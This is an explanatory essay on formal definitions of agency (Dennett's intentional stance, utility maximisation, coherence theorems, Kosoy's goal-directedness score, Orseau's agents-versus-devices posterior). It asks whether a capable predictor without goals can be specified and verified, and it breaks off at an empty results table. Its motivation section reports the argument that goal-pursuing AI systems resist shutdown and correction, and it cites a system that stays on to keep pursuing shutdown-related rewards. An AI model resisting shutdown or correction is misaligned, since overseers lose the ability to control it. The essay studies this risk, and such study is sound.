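# Formal Definitions of Agency, and Whether a Non-Agentic Computation Can Be Specified and Verified

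## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Agency, in philosophy and in computer science, is the capacity of a system to act rather than merely undergo events. Most accounts tie it to goals, in that an agent selects among possible outputs according to what they would bring about. A person is the standard example of an agent, and a stone is the standard counterexample. Researchers have no agreed definition that settles harder cases, such as thermostats, chess programs and large language models. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that come in degrees, including representation, goal-directedness and planning, instead of seeking a canonical definition. An older definition, by Wooldridge and Jennings, requires autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. *Active Inference* (2026) traces the current habit of equating agency with autonomy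 plus goal-directedness to this older definition, and argues that those two notions are not sufficient.

One practical question about agency is whether anyone can write down conditions that guarantee a computation lacks agency, and then check that a given system meets them. The conditions are easy to write if the computation can be trivial. A program that prints zero whatever its input, for example, has no goals on any sensible account. The question becomes hard when the computation must also be very capable, for instance able to forecast the result of an experiment at least as well as the scientists who run it.

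### Why anyone wants a capable system without goals

The interest comes largely from a worry about shutdown, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) sets out the usual argument. A system can't achieve most goals once it is off, so a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off if it can work this out, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Much the same reasoning applies to correction, since a system will probably not achieve its original goal if someone replaces that goal. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) points out a problem with planning to monitor an AI system and turn it off once it becomes dangerously capable, which is that the system may by then be able to stop the shutdown.

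Choosing a better goal is one response, but it is harder than it sounds, even if the goal is to shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a system that is rewarded for steps towards its own shutdown, comes to treat those steps as ends in themselves, and stays on to keep taking them.

Another response is to drop the first premise. If a system has no goal, shutting it down cannot frustrate one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, with a design they call Scientist AI. They attribute misalignment to goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. They think training can introduce this behaviour through imitation of human text, which carries human drives with it, and through reward for outputs that please human evaluators. Their proposal depends on the distinction between predicting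 what agents will do, which does not require sharing their goals, and being an agent that chooses its predictions to influence events.

Even without a motive, such a system would not be safe in every respect. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees do not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

### Defining, specifying and verifying

Answering the question involves three tasks. Defining agency means stating the property precisely enough to settle disputed cases. Specifying a non-agentic system means listing conditions on a computation, or on the process that produces it, that imply the computation is not agentic. Verifying means showing that a system someone has built meets those conditions.

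*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, breaks the production of an AI system into a similar but longer sequence: define, measure, train, test, deploy. Its example is a tool for proving inequalities. Success is clearly defined, since the tool must return either a formally checkable proof or the answer "unknown". Even so, the tool can fail at different stages for different reasons. It may prove a weaker statement than the mathematician intended, which is a fault in the definition, or it may pass its tests only because the test problems resemble the training problems.

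A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but no comparable procedure can determine whether a neural network has goals. The tasks of defining agency, specifying a computation that lacks it, and verifying that a network meets the specification also depend on one another. A specification based on a poor definition of agency achieves little, and even a sound one is of limited use if nobody can tell whether a network with billions of parameters satisfies it. If a definition makes agency a matter of degree, "lacks agency" can only mean "scores below some threshold", and someone has to choose that threshold.

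### Basic terms

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives a system's next output from what it has observed so far. "Take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 20 per cent" is a policy. In symbols, π(a | h) is the probability of output a after history h. A system, such as a vending machine, can have a policy without having a goal.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome or history, higher meaning more preferred: say 10 for staying dry with free hands, 8 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability under that policy. If u(τ) is the utility of a history τ, and Q_π(τ) is the probability of τ when the system follows policy π, then

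EU(π) = Σ_τ Q_π(τ) u(τ).

With a 30 per cent chance of rain, taking the umbrella scores 8 and leaving it at home scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The options tie at 20 per cent, so the umbrella policy above maximises expected utility for a person with these preferences.

A *causal model* is a graph of variables, with a mechanism for each, that can be used to work out what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. Setting a variable this way is called an *intervention*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as do(X = x), meaning that the value x replaces the usual mechanism of X while every other mechanism stays the same. Levine illustrates this with smoke. Seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, so P(fire | smoke) is high. Making smoke with a smoke machine need not raise it, so P(fire | do(smoke)) may be no higher than the probability of fire on an ordinary day. Goals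 concern what a system's outputs cause, so formal work on goal-directedness often relies on causal models.

A *Bayesian posterior* is the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Bayes's rule gives it as P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d), where h is the hypothesis, d is the data and P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before seeing the data. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. After two heads in a row, the posterior probability that it is two-headed is ½ divided by (½ + ¼ × ½), or 80 per cent. The prior and the data completely determine this number. The calculation doesn't depend on how people react to the result, which makes the posterior an attractive target for a predictor that is supposed to have no goals.

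### Six test cases

Any definition of agency has to deliver a verdict on particular systems, and six of them cover most of the difficulties.

Every definition of agency should exclude a falling stone, but excluding stones takes some care. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates this with a maze containing cheese, in which a stone replaces the mouse. Because the stone cannot move, random behaviour and the best possible pursuit of cheese look identical, and a careless measure cannot distinguish them.

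A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It has something like a target temperature, and it returns the room to that temperature after a disturbance such as an open window. But it does so only while the equipment around it stays the same. Levine points out that if someone wires its output to an air conditioner, a drop in temperature switches on the cooling and makes the room even colder.

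AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. One network, the policy network, takes a board position and returns a probability for each move. Without the search, it explores no future positions but still plays strong Go, because DeepMind trained it on the moves of human experts and then refined a version of it through self-play, with wins as the reward. The policy network is probably the most awkward of the six examples, because its training selected for winning, yet it is not obvious that anything inside it represents winning.

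A chess engine searches by generating moves, scoring the positions they lead to, and playing the move with the best score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a chess-playing AI as an example of a goal-directed system because the AI prefers winning to losing. Its goal is narrow, since the scores depend only on the board.

In this section, a weather forecaster is a program that takes in atmospheric measurements and returns probabilities for tomorrow's weather. Chai and Railton observe that people do not usually count pure predictors, such as image classifiers and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, as agents, because these systems take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. This reason is weaker than it looks, because publishing a forecast also affects the people who read it.

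The last case is a language model trained only to predict text, which researchers call a base model. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training lowers its average surprise at human writing, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* classes such a model as not goal-directed, and attributes the goals of chat assistants to later training on instructions and human feedback. Bengio and colleagues are more wary of the base model itself. The most accurate continuation of a blackmailer's letter, for example, is a threat, and they think that learning to imitate what people write plausibly includes learning to imitate their drives.

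### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known way of attributing goals to a system without examining its internal workings. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how a human opponent might predict the moves of a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, the opponent would trace its electrical states. From the *design stance*, he would follow its program, assuming that each part works as designed. Neither method is feasible in practice against a good chess computer, but the opponent can still ask which move would be most rational, given the goal of winning, the rules and the information available to the machine. In doing so he takes the *intentional stance*, treating the system as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what they make reasonable. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that any system whose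 behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense.

The problem is that the strategy seems to work on everything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could treat as a rational being that wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. This predicts that the lectern will stay put, and it does. Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it this way doesn't help people predict anything they couldn't predict before. The same reason excludes a falling stone, since the law of gravity already predicts its path. It is less decisive for a thermostat, because saying that the thermostat wants a warm room helps a layman slightly but doesn't help an engineer.

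Dennett does not want agency to depend on who is looking. He argues that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

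On this account, a computation lacks agency to the extent that treating it as a rational pursuer of goals doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its design. The question is then how much agency a computation has, rather than whether it has any. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett to AI safety, recommends this change of question. Levine also adopts the stance, but selectively. He accepts the old objection that the goals of a calculator or compiler belong only to its operator, but rejects that objection for AI agents. He notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the operator asks what the agent was trying to do.

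### Behaviour and mechanism

The intentional stance starts from behaviour. A purely behavioural definition of agency depends only on a system's policy, so two systems with the same input-output mapping count as equally agentic even if they work differently inside. A mechanistic definition depends on how the system computes its outputs, such as whether an internal state represents an outcome and guides the choice of output.

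*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that the behavioural approach is circular. If outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, it also becomes the criterion for agency, and a mimic with entirely different inner workings counts as an agent. Levine also notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. A man who walks past a café may dislike coffee, or he may think the café is shut.

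Some researchers train classifiers on a network's internal activations to detect goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that these classifiers have to generalise from examples that somebody has already picked out as goal-directed. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that any score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. This conclusion may be compatible with Dennett's view, though the two seem to conflict. The observer chooses the model, but how well that model fits is then as objective as any other fact about prediction.

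### The state of the definitions

Levine's survey describes a field that can measure something related to agency but has not settled what agency is. He places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on a rising scale and asks what increases along it. Until that is answered, he uses a stand-in, the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed at the evaluation organisation METR. It is the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Levine puts it at about sixteen hours for software tasks as of May 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

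METR (2026) warned that a time horizon is not the length of time for which a system can work independently, and that it varies greatly between domains. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. A more basic difficulty for the present question is that the time horizon measures capability, so a goalless predictor that could write a long, correct program in a single pass would also have a long horizon.

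Levine draws on two traditions to define an agent. Both give the agent a *world-model*, which is a set of probabilities for what it will observe in each state of the world and for how its actions change that state. In the first tradition, from economics and game theory, an agent is a *utility maximiser*. It updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and follows the policy with the highest expected utility. The serious drawback is that exact updating takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

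In the second, from theoretical neuroscience, an agent is an *active predictor*. Instead of a utility function, it has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. The agent acts to keep its observations unsurprising under g, as part of minimising a quantity called free energy. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

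The two views largely translate into each other. Let x_t be the observation at time t and set u(τ) = Σ_t log g(x_t). Then minimising expected surprise under g is the same as maximising expected utility. The views still differ on information, because an active predictor values learning about the hidden state of the world directly, while a utility maximiser values it only for the better choices it allows.

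The second view poses a problem for anyone who hopes to build a predictor without goals. It writes goals and predictions in the same mathematical form, so finding a probability distribution inside a system does not show which of the two it is. The way to tell is to check which one changes when the distribution and the world disagree. A weather forecaster that gave a high probability to sun and then registers rain revises its probabilities, whereas the creature in the cold keeps its distribution and changes its temperature.

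## Agents as utility maximisers, and why every behaviour qualifies

Economics and game theory define an agent as a utility maximiser. If an observer may choose the utility function after watching the system, this definition excludes nothing, not even a stone, because some utility function always fits the behaviour. The definition is demanding only when the utility function is fixed in advance, since any particular policy does badly on most utility functions. Several later definitions of agency are attempts to limit the observer's choice.

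### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this model its foundation in the 1940s. They started from preferences rather than numerical utilities. The preferences are between *lotteries*, which are gambles that yield outcomes with stated probabilities, and they must satisfy four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. *Independence* requires that an agent who prefers X to Y still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. *Continuity* rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it ranks Y below a gamble between X and Z that almost certainly yields X, and above one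 that almost certainly yields Z.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. The utilities come from choices between gambles. In the umbrella example, staying dry with free hands was worth 10, carrying an umbrella 8, and getting wet 0. The 8 means that the person is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of staying dry with free hands and a 20 per cent chance of getting wet. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales.

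The theorem requires only that the agent's preferences match a ranking by expected utility. The agent need not calculate expected utilities or contain anything that represents u.

### A utility function for any policy

Suppose an observer knows a system's whole policy π, and that π is deterministic. Define a utility function over complete histories, including the system's own outputs:

u_π(τ) = 1 if every output in τ is the one π gives at that point, and 0 otherwise.

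Following π always produces a matching history, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can score higher, so π maximises expected utility. A policy that chooses at random also qualifies if the function assigns 1 to every history the policy could produce. An even simpler function assigns 0 to every history, and every policy maximises it.

For a stone, the function assigns a utility of 1 if the stone never does anything of its own accord, so its utility is 1. The same function works for a robot that has working motors but never switches them on, so the result doesn't depend on the stone having no alternatives. For a thermostat, the function assigns 1 if the heater runs whenever the room is too cold and at no other time.

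In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) uses this construction against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument is that a very capable system will avoid obvious inconsistencies in its choices, so it will look like an expected-utility maximiser, and will therefore pursue goals and resist interference. Shah accepts that such a system will look like a maximiser but denies that this tells us anything. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise some utility function, but neither seems to have a goal, and it is not clear what exploiting them would mean.

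These examples are not very intelligent, but Shah argues that an intelligent system need not be goal-directed either. It could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about various outcomes, without using that model to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but replies that this objection relies on facts about what humans build, not on a theorem about rationality. He also expects a system that maximises an *explicitly represented* utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

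Critics have mostly accepted the argument's logic but disputed its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls the argument technically sound but objects that it misses a connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that pressure towards consistency is still pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, defined as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concedes that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence.

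I think some systems do face pressure to choose consistently, but only if they already have goals that inconsistent choices could frustrate. The twitching robot has no such goals, though training can supply them. Reinforcement learning usually grades a system on final outcomes, so a policy that runs in circles and wastes energy scores badly, even though some utility function over histories would assign running in circles the highest utility. The goal then comes from the grading, not from the axioms.

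### Whether there are any coherence theorems

An earlier step in the argument that Shah criticised is the claim that a capable system will look like an expected-utility maximiser. People in AI safety usually support this claim by saying that, according to "coherence theorems", any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

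The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem establishes this. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), written under the name EJT, he points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that people whose probabilities break certain rules will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but those arguments restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it concerns dominated policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

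Thornley attacks the completeness axiom. An agent may prefer neither of two options because it is indifferent or because it has a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

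The argument against preference gaps is that they can leave this person worse off. If she has the egg and a dollar and is offered the album in exchange for both, she may accept, since she does not prefer what she has. If she is then offered the egg alone in exchange for the album, she may accept again. She would then have lost a dollar, even though she knew about both offers in advance.

Thornley replies that her preferences never forced her to make both swaps. She can adopt a rule never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices, the rule protects her from every such trap and never makes her act against a preference. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a version of the trap in which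 each step is compulsory. But it assumes that past options don't affect what it is rational to choose now, and her rule violates that assumption.

Some of the replies dispute the wording. One commenter thought it absurd to deny that the cited theorems are coherence theorems when they clearly concern coherence, an objection the title invites. A more substantial objection is that the rule only hides the completeness of her preferences. From outside, an agent that remembers what it turned down may look just like one that ranks the options as equal. Thornley called these great points and wrote that he was still working out his view of them. Another reader doubted the objection, because her choices in this sequence of offers do not reveal what she would do if simply offered the egg or the album.

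Another commenter argued that decision theory deals only with external behaviour, so internal gaps are irrelevant. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. Nobody can predict whether it will change its behaviour without first specifying what its preferences are about.

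This also reconciles Shah's claim that every behaviour maximises some utility function with Thornley's claim that agents with incomplete preferences maximise none. Shah lets an observer choose the objects of preference after seeing the behaviour, and those objects can be as detailed as complete histories. Thornley fixes the objects first and asks whether one utility function over them captures all of the agent's preferences. The woman with the album has no utility function over eggs and albums, but her policy still maximises u_π.

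The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy thinks disputes over single axioms are misdirected. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) treats a coherence theorem as evidence, rather than conclusive proof, that expected utility is a useful model, and gives more weight to the theories built on expected utility, such as control theory and game theory. This is a reasonable defence of using expected utility to model agents, but it does not help to identify which systems are agents. Kosoy lists that as a separate open problem.

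### Restricting the utility function

An obvious repair is to let utility depend only on outcomes, not on how the system behaved along the way, and this does exclude some behaviour. Suppose a robot always moves from the kitchen to the hall, from the hall to the bedroom and from the bedroom back to the kitchen, using a little battery power each time. If each move has to be worth the battery power it uses, and utility depends only on the battery level and the room the robot ends up in, then the hall must be better than the kitchen, the bedroom better than the hall, and the kitchen better than the bedroom. No utility function can rank the rooms this way, but one defined over whole histories can still fit the robot's behaviour by giving higher utility to histories in which it keeps circling.

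The stone still counts as a utility maximiser under this restriction, because it maximises a function that equals 1 if the stone is where it is now, and that function depends only on an outcome. The restriction may also exclude too much. Shah notes that snapshots of the world cannot capture everything people are interested in, and sees no particular reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be over snapshots. Someone also has to specify which facts count as outcomes. Standard models of reinforcement learning define utility over what the agent observes, but as Kosoy points out, a person may care how many people suffer from malaria without ever observing the number.

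Another repair is to allow only simple utility functions. This works well for complicated policies. Writing out u_π for AlphaGo's policy network requires writing out the network's millions of parameters, whereas the rules of Go and the instruction to win fit on about a page. But simple policies have simple contrived utility functions. "Never do anything" is about as short as a goal can be, so the stone and the twitching robot still qualify as agents under a simplicity requirement alone.

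Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, restrict the functions differently and use the result to measure goal-directedness. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probabilities under two ways of generating policies, such as picking one at random and picking a near-optimal one for a random reward function. A stricter version uses *sparse* reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, so that a good policy has to plan several steps ahead.

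They tried this on 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to distinguish optimised policies from random ones. The most informative clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state when it could have moved on. Staying was a sign of randomness, so a stone would at least be classed correctly, as not optimised. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, giving it feedback on either one word fragment per text or all of them. A classifier could largely distinguish the resulting models by their internal activations, even on a second dataset. This second experiment is weaker evidence, because the classifier detects the kind of feedback the model received, and receiving sparse feedback is not the same as having a goal.

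### Measuring how improbable the success is

A stone that stays where it is has not achieved anything difficult. This suggests measuring how hard it would be to do as well by chance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a measure, which he called *optimisation power*. In the definition of Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, one takes a preference ordering over possible outcomes, finds the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, and converts it to bits:

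optimisation power = −log₂ (fraction of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

Suppose an unheated room is equally likely to be at any temperature from 0 to 32°C, and a thermostat set to 20°C leaves it half a degree off target. The outcomes at least as good run from 19.5 to 20.5°C, which is 1/32 of the range, so the thermostat has exerted 5 bits of optimisation power. If it had missed by two degrees, the fraction would be 4/32 and the power 3 bits. If the fraction were one in a million, the power would be 19.9 bits.

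The number of bits depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise. If the room would have stayed between 18 and 22°C anyway, the same accurate thermostat exerts only 2 bits of optimisation. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a similar concern by questioning what "a million random tries" means. A reader of Yudkowsky's post also objected on statistical grounds that if every optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimiser was at work.

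Optimisation power also allows contrived goals, because it is measured against a preference ordering. If we divide a field into a million equal patches and rank them by their distance from the patch where the stone lies, the stone has 19.9 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, a random-looking sequence of 30 coin flips. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it exerted 30 bits. But specifying what the mind wanted also takes 30 bits, so supposing a mind explains nothing. He accepts a goal only if positing it shortens the total description of events, including the description of the goal, and if no description without a goal is as good. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because "it always lands heads" is as good a description as "it wants to land heads".

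This is close to Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, except that it counts bits instead of judging usefulness. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues later made the comparison Bayesian by asking whether a system is more likely to be an agent or a mere device. That paper instead measures how well a goal predicts the system's choices.

### Kosoy's definition

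Kosoy's definition builds the cost of stating the goal into the measure. It also draws policies at random instead of outcomes, which removes the credit a system gets for living in a favourable environment. *PreDCA*, another author's summary of her work, gives the central quantity as the probability that a random policy would achieve at least as much utility as the system's actual one. If short programs are more likely in the draw, one can write the score of a policy π for a goal u as

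score(π, u) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as π by u] − K(u),

where K(u) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes u. The goal-directedness of π is its score for whichever goal gives the highest one. With invented numbers, if one random program in 2⁵⁰⁰ plays Go as well as a given system, and the aim of winning at Go takes 300 bits to state, the system scores 200.

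Kosoy's own early statement uses program length in place of the probability. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function u and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(u) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

The prior ζ represents the beliefs that the observer attributes to the system, and the term D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far they depart from a standard prior ζ₀ that favours simple worlds. Without this term, an observer could make the stone look like an agent by supposing it believes that any movement would be disastrous. The two versions are closely related, because a program of length K is drawn at random with probability roughly 2⁻ᴷ.

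The contrived function u_π now gives a score of about zero. It takes about K(π) bits to state, and a random program matches π with probability about 2^−K(π), so the two terms cancel. The stone also scores low, for a simpler reason. If a program that does nothing is 10 bits long, at least about one random program in a thousand does as well as the stone, whatever the goal, so the stone's score cannot exceed about 10 bits. A thermostat scores slightly higher.

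A very short program can play perfect chess by following every continuation to the end of the game, though it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. If programs are weighted only by length, good chess is therefore never improbable, and even the best engine scores close to nothing. To address this, Kosoy has a version of the score that also counts a program's running time and memory, and the time and memory spent preparing it. Chess engines can do well on that version because playing well takes far more computation than recognising a win. AlphaGo's policy network could also do well, even if nothing inside it represents winning, because the score depends only on its moves and the resources needed to produce them.

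### Why simplicity does not separate goals from irrationality

All of this assumes that a system is good at achieving its goal. People often are not, so an observer has to infer both a person's goal and how they fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify both.

They split a policy π into a reward function and a *planner*, which is a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour. Many pairs produce the same policy. One pair combines a perfectly rational planner with the contrived reward u_π. Another combines a planner that always does the worst possible thing with the reward −u_π. A third combines a reward of zero with a planner that follows π whatever the reward. Each takes barely more bits to state than π, so these degenerate pairs are among the simplest. A pair that a human would consider reasonable, with recognisable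 values in the reward and recognisable biases in the planner, is more complex because it contains information that the behaviour does not. More observations cannot distinguish the pairs, since they all predict the same behaviour. Somebody who acts on the wrong pair could serve the observed person's real preferences almost as badly as possible.

Kosoy describes Armstrong and Mindermann as concluding that it is essentially impossible to attribute a utility function from behaviour alone, and she argues the opposite. Her definition avoids the degenerate pairs because it excludes perverse and indifferent planners and gives higher scores to goals that are much simpler than the behaviour they account for. A program that loses at chess with great skill scores highly for the goal of losing and not for the goal of winning. But the definition assumes competence. A system that pursues a goal badly, as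 a person with strong biases might, may score low for that goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains for such systems.

The pair with zero reward describes a system with no goal, and it is about as simple as the pair in which the system is perfectly rational. Simplicity alone therefore can't show that a system lacks goals either.

### What a specification of non-agency has to fix

If an agent is anything that maximises some utility function, then every computation is an agent. A program that prints zero whatever its input, for example, maximises a utility function that is highest when the output is zero. So no system can meet a specification that requires it to maximise no utility function.

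A usable specification has to name a class of goals 𝒰 and a threshold t, and require that score(π, u) stay below t for every u in 𝒰. The threshold is partly a matter of judgement, and because K is uncomputable in general, anyone checking the condition with Kosoy's score would need approximations. Choosing the class of goals is harder. Suppose 𝒰 includes the accuracy of the weather forecaster's predictions under some standard scoring rule. That goal takes a few lines to state, and short programs that use little compute forecast much less well, so a good forecaster gets a high score on the version of Kosoy's definition that counts computation. So does a good base model if the goal is assigning high probability to human text. If 𝒰 includes goals like these, such systems count as more agentic as they get better at predicting, and a threshold low enough to exclude agents would also exclude capable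 predictors.

Now let 𝒰 contain only goals about the weather itself. Forecasts hardly affect the weather, so a random policy does about as well as the forecaster on any of these goals, and the forecaster's score is no higher than zero. Someone who wants a capable predictor without goals therefore has to exclude accuracy from the forbidden class but include goals about the predictions' effects.

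## Agents and devices: agency as the shorter description

Kosoy's score measures how hard it is to match a system's performance. Another approach is to compare two descriptions of the same behaviour and judge which is better. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system as a *device* by giving its input-output mapping directly, and as an *agent* by giving a function that it optimises. Every system can be described both ways, so they calculate the probability, for a particular observer, that the system is an agent.

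*Agents and Devices* begins with examples from Dennett. A thrown stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path without mentioning a goal, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

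AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent, even though it only reacts to the current board, because the goal of winning at Go is much simpler to state than the network's weights. As with Kosoy's score, this classification depends only on the network's moves.

### The two mixtures

The observer sees a sequence of inputs x and outputs y, which together form a *trajectory*. Since the observer doesn't know which device or which goal might explain it, the method averages over many candidates. Statisticians call such a weighted average a *mixture*. The device mixture is

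M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x),

where d(y | x) is the probability that device d would respond to the inputs x with the outputs y, and w_d is the weight the observer gives that device in advance. The agent mixture is

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x),

where π_u is the policy of an agent with utility function u. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so Bayes's rule reduces to

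P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

To predict behavior from a utility function, an observer must also specify how well the agent pursues it. Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent follows an *ε-greedy* policy: it works out which actions have the highest expected utility in its environment, takes one of them with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise takes one of the remaining actions at random. The observer then works backward from the actions to the goal by calculating how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate goal.

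The observer doesn't know ε either, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose there are A possible actions, exactly one of which is best at each step, and the system takes the best action in m out of T steps. The average is then

π_u(y | x) = (1/(A − 1))^(T−m) × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps out of T. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability 1 − ε equally. This disposes of one contrived goal from the previous section, the utility function that is zero everywhere. It makes all actions equally good, so it predicts behaviour no better than random guessing does.

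Behaviour often doesn't show exactly which goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The mixture partly avoids this problem because it adds up the support for every listed version of the goal without selecting one.

The ε-greedy assumption is cruder because it makes all mistakes equally likely. A weak chess player is much more likely to miss a subtle threat than to give away a queen for nothing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses a different model of imperfect behaviour, derived from the principle of maximum entropy.

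### A posterior by hand

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The agent mixture has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. An agent in this mixture knows the whole maze and can plan a route.

A device responds only to its last move and to the cell ahead of it, which may be a wall, empty, or one of the four balloons, so there are 24 possible contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each context, which gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The mixture also includes devices that choose at random, with all combinations of probabilities equally likely in advance. If a context has occurred n times and the triangle moved right on k of them, the device mixture therefore gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) to its moving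 right the next time that context occurs.

Suppose the triangle is in a corridor, facing right, with the magenta balloon some way ahead and the other three behind. It moves right five times, and the cell ahead is empty each time. The context never changes, so the device mixture gives these moves probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8. Their product is 1/56, or about 0.0179.

For the magenta goal, all five moves are the best available, and the formula gives 1/6. For each of the other goals, all five are mistakes, which gives (1/3)⁵ × 1/6, or 1/1458. The agent mixture averages the four goals:

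M_g = ¼ × (1/6 + 3/1458) = 0.0422.

The posterior probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.0422 / (0.0422 + 0.0179), or about 70 per cent.

After twenty such moves it would be about 95 per cent. This is slightly odd, because "keep going straight" describes the movement just as well. A long straight walk towards a balloon counts as strong evidence of a goal because this device mixture gives simple rules no more weight than complicated ones.

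### What the experiments found

The experimenters could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. The scores below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the trajectory, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
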